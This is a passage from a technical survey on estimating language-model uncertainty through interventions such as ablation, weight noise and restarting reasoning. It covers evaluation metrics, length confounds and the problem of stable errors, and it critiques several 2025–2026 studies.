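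In some larger models, the estimate correlated well with the share of wrong labels. For Llama 2 70B on vocabulary questions, the rank correlation was 0.798, but ordinary entropy, which doesn't separate uncertainty by source, reached 0.734. Across five models and five datasets, the estimate beat ordinary entropy in 16 of 25 cases, often by less than 0.02.

It also correlated less with changes to the query than ordinary entropy did. For Llama 2 70B, the correlations were 0.026 and 0.081, respectively. A correlation near zero is desirable, but an estimate that never responded to anything would also produce one. The comparison with other methods may contain an error, because for Mistral 7B, two of those methods have exactly the same correlations with changes to the query (0.557 and 0.457) as with wrong labels on the same dataset.

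A deeper problem is how Chung and colleagues selected the tests. They applied the method of Jayasekera and colleagues to artificial data and kept only the changes that seemed to affect one kind of uncertainty without the other. They dropped making the query more ambiguous and varying the number of examples, because each affected both kinds. The tests therefore assume that the earlier decomposition was right and leave out cases where the sources are hardest to separate.

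The reason for including altered queries is unclear because the main text and appendix disagree. According to the main text, moving the query away from the examples raised epistemic uncertainty and left aleatoric uncertainty mostly unchanged, but the appendix reports the opposite for larger models. One of these may be a mistake, but the choice of test depends on which is right. Controlled changes to the examples are still a useful check, because a measure that doesn't respond to contradictory labels clearly misses some of the uncertainty.

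### Removing parts of the model

The same design can trace uncertainty to parts of the model instead of parts of the input. Adding random noise to the activations tests whether an answer is stable, while ablation removes a chosen component to find out what depended on it. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ablation in *SCIURus* to test whether the components that produce a model's answer also produce its confidence.

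The experiments used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on questions that require recalling facts. Each model gave 32 sampled answers to each question, and a probe was trained to predict the share of correct answers from the model's last layer. The probe's output served as the measure of confidence.

In one experiment, they set the output of a single attention or MLP layer to zero and measured the change in both accuracy and confidence. If the same components produce both, a component whose removal greatly changes one should also greatly change the other. They predicted that the drop in accuracy would equal the absolute change in the probe's output. This prediction had a median R² of 0.33 and did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

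In another experiment, Teplica and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They erased the words that named the subject of a question, then restored the original hidden state at one place at a time. Where this restored the probability of the correct answer, it usually restored the confidence too. For most questions, the change in confidence explained more than 60% of the variation in how much the correct answer's probability recovered. They conclude that answers and confidence come largely from the same parts of the model.

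The evidence supports a considerable overlap, but some of it could arise without a specific connection between knowledge and confidence. Teplica and colleagues warn that removing an early or late layer sometimes leaves the model unable to produce coherent language. Accuracy would then collapse, and the probe would receive activations unlike those it was trained on. The probe also reads the last layer, which the model uses to produce its answer, so damage to that layer's input is likely to affect both the answer and the probe's output. The experiment that restores hidden states is more convincing because it changes only information about the question's subject.

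Redundant components cause the same problem as the two wordings and two documents. Suppose a model can recall a fact using either of two components, so its accuracy is 0.9 unless both are removed, when it falls to 0.1. Removing them one at a time would make both seem unimportant. Similarly, Teplica and colleagues found that restoring only one word of "Google Street View" had little effect, because the model needed more than one to identify the subject.

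They therefore also removed random groups of components, leaving out each component 20% of the time, and used linear regression to estimate each component's effect. The estimated effects on accuracy and confidence were correlated more strongly than chance would explain in all but one combination of model and dataset. In the example with two redundant components, this method would correctly show that both matter, with an estimated effect of −0.16 each. But the regression has no interaction terms, so it would predict an accuracy of 0.61 with both components missing, when the actual accuracy is 0.1.

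## What divergence does and does not say about confidence

Divergence measures how much an answer depends on what the researcher changed. People usually want to know whether the answer is right, and divergence is some evidence of that because models tend to give more varied answers to questions they get wrong. But a model can also keep a wrong answer after the change, or switch away from a right one.

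### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, had models continue from many intermediate points in their solutions to competition maths problems. On some problems, nearly every continuation ended in the same correct answer. On others, the continuations ended in many different answers, most of them wrong. In both cases, agreement among the continuations matched correctness, as one would hope.

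An answer can also be unstable but correct. In the binary-digit problem, the model reached the correct answer, 19, much less often without its plan to convert the number to decimal, so a filter that rejects unstable answers could discard it.

Stable errors are hard to detect because the spread of answers doesn't distinguish them from correct answers. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for them on questions that a model had answered correctly once under greedy decoding and five more times when sampling. They put a short preamble before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the questions that the model now got wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Instruction-tuned models were more certain of their errors. About a fifth of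 the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

Two different preambles also tended to produce confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error under at least one preamble had one under both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

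These errors are stable only while the prompt stays the same, though. Simhi and colleagues selected cases in which the model knew the answer but got it wrong when a preamble was added. Resampling the prompt with the preamble would keep giving the same error, but comparing the answers with and without the preamble would give a divergence close to the maximum. Changing the wording can therefore catch such errors if the researcher thinks of the right change.

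Rewording is less likely to help if the model never learned the right answer. *HACK* (2025) notes that such a model can still give a wrong answer with high certainty, and distinguishes this from a model giving a wrong answer with high certainty despite having learned the right one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats across samples, whatever their cause. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or more. All four types of detector in the study performed poorly on repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's hidden states improved detection, because different models often repeat different errors.

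If this trend continues, divergence will detect a shrinking share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model gives unstable wrong answers to 30% of questions and stable wrong answers to 5%, while a larger model gives each kind to 5%. Stable errors rise from one seventh of all errors to half, although they are just as frequent as before.

Perturbing the weights doesn't obviously solve the problem. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, estimated how much the probability of a model's final answer would vary if small random noise were added to every weight. Across five models, this variance was generally lower when the final answer was wrong. They suggest that the training data supported the wrong answers better than the right ones. Other explanations are possible, since a probability close to 0 or 1 also moves very little. On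 this evidence, though, it would be a mistake to treat an answer's resistance to small weight changes as a sign that it is true.

### Settled answers

Late in a response, divergence is usually low whatever the quality of the answer, as it was once the model had named Mia Sara.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early this happens in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

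1. A probe predicted the answer from the hidden states up to that point.
2. The model had to answer immediately.
3. Another language model read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions require more steps, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The contrast was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. In one MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start, yet DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. Resampling any one sentence from those passes would probably have left the answer unchanged.

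Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They trained the probe to predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so its predictions don't show whether that answer is correct. Low divergence has the same limitation. It shows that the model will probably give a particular answer from this point, which could be because it recalled a fact correctly, recalled something false, or made a mistake 20 sentences earlier.

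Their early-stopping experiment supports this reading. Ending DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The remaining text therefore added little accuracy, but the early answers were about as fallible as the final ones.

A model's answer can change even after it seems settled. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as the model worked through the choices. At step 38, the model identified the code's syntax as Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Measuring divergence just before that step might have shown very little.

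Models may also settle on an action before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from the hidden states whether a model would call an external tool, sometimes before the first reasoning token. Steering those states reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. So when a model argues fluently for a stable choice, that is weak evidence that the argument produced the choice.

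### Questions with two readings

High divergence is just as ambiguous as low divergence. Grünefeld and colleagues describe two versions of a die-rolling problem that differ only in a name and the size of the die. The task in both is to find how much more likely one event is than another. Qwen 3's responses to both versions correctly calculate the probabilities as 50% and 25% and consider whether to report the difference or the ratio. One response gives the difference, 25%, which the benchmark marks as correct, while the other gives the ratio, 200%, which counts as wrong.

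An intervention at the sentence where the model chooses between the readings would probably produce a large divergence. The divergence would correctly identify a fork, but it wouldn't show that the model was bad at probability. Grünefeld and colleagues found a peak in uncertainty where the model committed to the ratio in the incorrect response, and another where it committed to the difference in the correct one. Both peaks mark the choice of reading, and the ratio is an error only because the benchmark's answer key uses the difference.

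Asking for the difference "in percentage points" would help show whether the wording caused the divergence. The researcher also has to rule out sampling noise and, if the intervention inserts an answer, the model's general tendency to defer to the prompt.

### Ranking errors and stating a probability

To test whether divergence predicts errors, we need questions with known answers and a way to score the predictions. Three common scores measure different things. Let $u_i$ be the uncertainty of answer $i$, let $c_i$ be the confidence someone assigns to it, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

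AUROC measures only how well uncertainty ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(u_{\text{wrong}}>u_{\text{right}})+\tfrac12P(u_{\text{wrong}}=u_{\text{right}})$$

The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ answers, it compares the average confidence with the share of right answers:

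$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and three methods assign these confidences:

| Confidence if right | Confidence if wrong | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The first row's method ranks the answers perfectly but is badly overconfident. The second row's method is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The third row's method is the most useful, although its ECE is higher than the second's.

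Divergence is not the probability that an answer is wrong, so a good AUROC for a divergence score is not evidence that the score is calibrated. If an intervention moves 30% of the outcome probability, that doesn't mean the answer has a 70% chance of being right. Changing the intervention or the size of the perturbation would change the divergence without changing the original answer.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) recommends learning the conversion from examples with isotonic regression, which fits a curve to uncertainty scores and measured answer quality. Confidence on this curve never rises with uncertainty, so the ranking stays essentially the same while the numbers become interpretable. In the first row of the table, it would turn 0.99 into 1 and 0.97 into 0. The data used to fit the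 curve have to resemble the questions people will apply it to.

A method can rank answers well and be well calibrated, yet still assign high confidence to stable errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Eighty of the wrong answers are less stable than every right answer, but the other 20 are more stable than every right answer. The AUROC is 0.80, which is better than most methods achieve. Isotonic regression can't assign lower confidence to more stable answers, so it groups those 20 with the 900 right answers and gives all of them $900/920\approx98\%$. The confidence scores are then perfectly calibrated on these data, even though the 20 most stable answers are all wrong. Simhi and colleagues make a similar criticism of relying on AUROC. It helps to also report the error rate among the most stable answers.

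### Restarting a solution partway through

*Beyond the Last Answer* is the most direct attempt to relate errors to the spread of answers from intermediate points. Hammoud and colleagues had seven open models solve the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams by greedy decoding. They cut each solution wherever a word such as "wait", "alternatively" or "hmm" began a new thought, then had the model finish the problem from the end of each piece. On average, the resulting answers had lower entropy on problems that the original solution got right.

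Taking the most common of these answers often improved accuracy too. The largest gains were 13.3 percentage points on the 2024 exam and 10 points on the 2025 exam, or four and three more problems out of 30. Accuracy fell in two cases, by two problems in one and one problem in the other. Hammoud and colleagues say they never saw a problem where the original answer was right and the most common one was wrong, but accuracy can't fall without such a problem.

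The entropy result is less informative because longer solutions usually contain more cuts and so produce more answers. The maximum entropy is 3 bits for 8 answers and 5 bits for 32. Wrong solutions are often longer, so they will tend to have higher entropy even if each continuation is equally reliable. Comparing solutions with the same number of cuts would remove this effect.

The source of the spread is also unclear. The entropy comparison used greedy continuations, and greedy decoding from an unchanged prefix should reproduce the original solution, giving an entropy of zero. The differences must come from something else, perhaps rounding or a slight change in how the prompt presents the unfinished reasoning.

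The token limit is another possibility. Each call to the model could generate up to 8,192 tokens, so a prefix plus its continuation could be longer than the original solution was allowed to be. If the original was cut off at the limit, a restart could finish it, which might also explain some of the gain in accuracy.

Hammoud and colleagues suggest showing users the entropy as a sign of how likely an answer is to be correct. They report averages for right and wrong solutions, but no AUROC or calibration score, so we can't tell how well entropy predicts whether a single answer is correct. They also don't compare it with the entropy of the same number of complete solutions, which would be the natural baseline.

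### How much of the signal is length?

Braun, Loose and colleagues examined the problem of length more generally in *U-Space* (2026). They gave three reasoning models of roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. On every benchmark, the median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one. Simply treating longer responses as more uncertain gave an average AUROC of 0.686.

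They then sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results:

| Score | What it uses | AUROC | AUROC at similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | Random changes to the weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | One response | 0.673 | 0.659 |
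| U-Lens | Hidden state and token entropy of one response | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR barely outperformed response length. Its apparent advantage over semantic entropy reversed when the responses had similar lengths, which confirms that length is a serious confound for TokUR.

Comparing responses of similar length doesn't show why a score depends on length, so Braun and colleagues also changed the length directly. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, without reasoning. They then inserted a count ("1, 2, 3, …") of up to 20,000 tokens into the reasoning section, keeping the question and answer the same, and checked that the answer remained the model's most likely continuation.

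Scores that add up over tokens, including TokUR, rose steadily with the padding. Scores that average over tokens moved towards the value for the counting sequence. Suppose a five-token answer has an uncertainty of 0.1 per token and is padded with a 20,000-token count at 0.001 per token. The total rises from 0.5 to 20.5, which makes the answer look far less certain, while the average falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, which makes it look far more certain.

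The test is limited because real reasoning is much less predictable than counting and the questions were very easy. A greedy answer can also stay the same while its probability drops from 99% to 51%, so the check doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence was constant. But Gemma is unlikely to have become both much more and much less certain about the colour of snow, so most of the movement must come from the arithmetic.

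Some divergence measures also depend on length. The survival rate, a count of forks and a sum of distances along a response all vary with the number of positions, so they need a comparison with length. Comparing the final answers from two prefixes involves no sum over tokens, so padding wouldn't automatically change the result.

Matching lengths can also remove useful evidence. If a model writes more because it is unsure, length is a sign of uncertainty, and someone who only wants to catch errors should use it. The matched score measures only what a method adds to counting tokens.

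U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' method, had the highest average AUROC both before and after matching. It starts with lists of words that express ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence, general uncertainty or certainty. An approximation of the model's later layers turns these words into directions among the hidden states, and the four uncertainty directions span a space called U-Space. U-Lens measures how far the hidden state at the end of the reasoning points towards the uncertainty directions, then multiplies this by the average token entropy of the reasoning. It needs no extra samples or labelled answers.

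Counting uncertainty words gave an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.63, so the measure isn't just detecting hedging in the text. Multiplying the hidden-state part by token entropy doesn't always help. For Magistral, it lowered the score before length matching from 0.685 to 0.657.

Braun and colleagues also present the four directions as showing why a model is uncertain. Adding the ambiguity direction during reasoning made a model lose confidence, so the direction does affect the output. It is less clear whether it identifies ambiguity in particular. They derived the directions separately, from 12 pairs of prompts per category, and the directions decoded into fitting words such as "ambiguous" and "controversial". But the directions for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence overlapped considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65. A stronger test would use questions with a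 known source of uncertainty and check whether the matching direction dominates.

### Scores that perturb nothing

Using an intervention to predict errors is worth the extra computation only if it beats simpler scores. Vashurin and colleagues compared many such scores across 11 tasks using a prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A ratio of 1 means that the score ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than random.

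For answers of one or two characters, answer probability scored 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.64, so sampling extra answers brought no benefit. For outputs of 211 to 1,000 characters, answer probability fell to 0.26, semantic entropy scored 0.44, and the best method, which compares the meanings of sampled answers in pairs, scored 0.64. The short and long outputs came mostly from different tasks, so length may not fully explain the difference. A study that tests an intervention on multiple-choice questions should still include answer probability as a baseline, because it takes almost no extra computation and is hard to outperform on such short answers.

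Claim-conditioned probability, one of the best methods in the benchmark, makes a small intervention. It replaces individual tokens in a claim with likely alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes, so it can ignore uncertainty that concerns only wording. It doesn't generate new continuations. On claims in English biographies written by Mistral 7B, it detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim. This suggests that looking at the alternatives to a token can help even without sampling what follows them.

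Grünefeld and colleagues instead tracked how uncertainty changed during a single response. They summarised each of six uncertainty measures by its average early, midway and late in the response, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. Classifiers trained on these 30 numbers predicted whether the final answer was right.

The best AUROC was 0.807, for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, but for the same model on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, it was only 0.519. On GSM8K, the simpler of the two classifiers scored between 0.727 and 0.807 across the five models. On ProntoQA, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 only for Llama 3.1. The classifiers were also trained on labeled responses to the same benchmark, which semantic entropy and most interventions don't need. Braun and colleagues found that other trained classifiers lost 10 to 22 percentage points of AUROC when tested on a new benchmark, so 0.807 is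 a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar questions.

Grünefeld and colleagues reached 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. This would be useful for stopping bad responses early, but 300 tokens can be an entire solution to a school maths problem. Length may also matter, because if uncertainty falls by the same total amount in a short response and a long one, its slope per token is flatter in the long one. Adding length as a baseline would show how much the shape of the curve adds.

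### A comparison at equal cost

None of these studies compares an intervention with plain resampling when both use the same number of tokens. *U-Space* comes closest by comparing TokUR with semantic entropy, but TokUR involved rereading one existing response five times, while semantic entropy required generating ten new ones. Generating a long response takes much more computation than rereading it, so TokUR used less computation.

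The experiments that added noise to Llama 2's activations or spread its answers over several wordings of the question compared equal numbers of answers with and without the intervention, and both interventions helped. These results are encouraging, but writing paraphrases uses extra tokens, and neither study matched the total number of tokens. For replacing tokens or reasoning steps, there is no comparison even with equal numbers of answers.

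Plain resampling should be hard to beat in that case, because complete responses already include the alternative tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Their spread therefore reflects the same choices that token replacement tests one by one. The original token-by-token method used roughly a million tokens for one response, enough to sample 4,000 complete responses of 250 tokens each. Replacing tokens can show where the answer changed, but it predicts errors better than resampling only if that location carries information that the overall spread of answers lacks. Changing the wording or weights is more promising, because it can produce answers that the original prompt and model rarely give.

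A fair test would give every method the same questions, model and token budget. Everything a method generates would count toward its budget, including paraphrases, judges' verdicts and the responses used to build steering vectors. The test would repeat the comparison at several budgets, since an intervention that does better than other methods with 5,000 tokens might do worse with 500,000. The baselines should include length and answer probability.

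For this test, researchers should report AUROC with and without length matching, and fit any conversion to probabilities on separate questions before measuring the Brier score and ECE. They should also report results separately for errors that the model repeats in nearly every ordinary sample. Resampling inherently can't detect these errors, so an intervention could improve on it most there.
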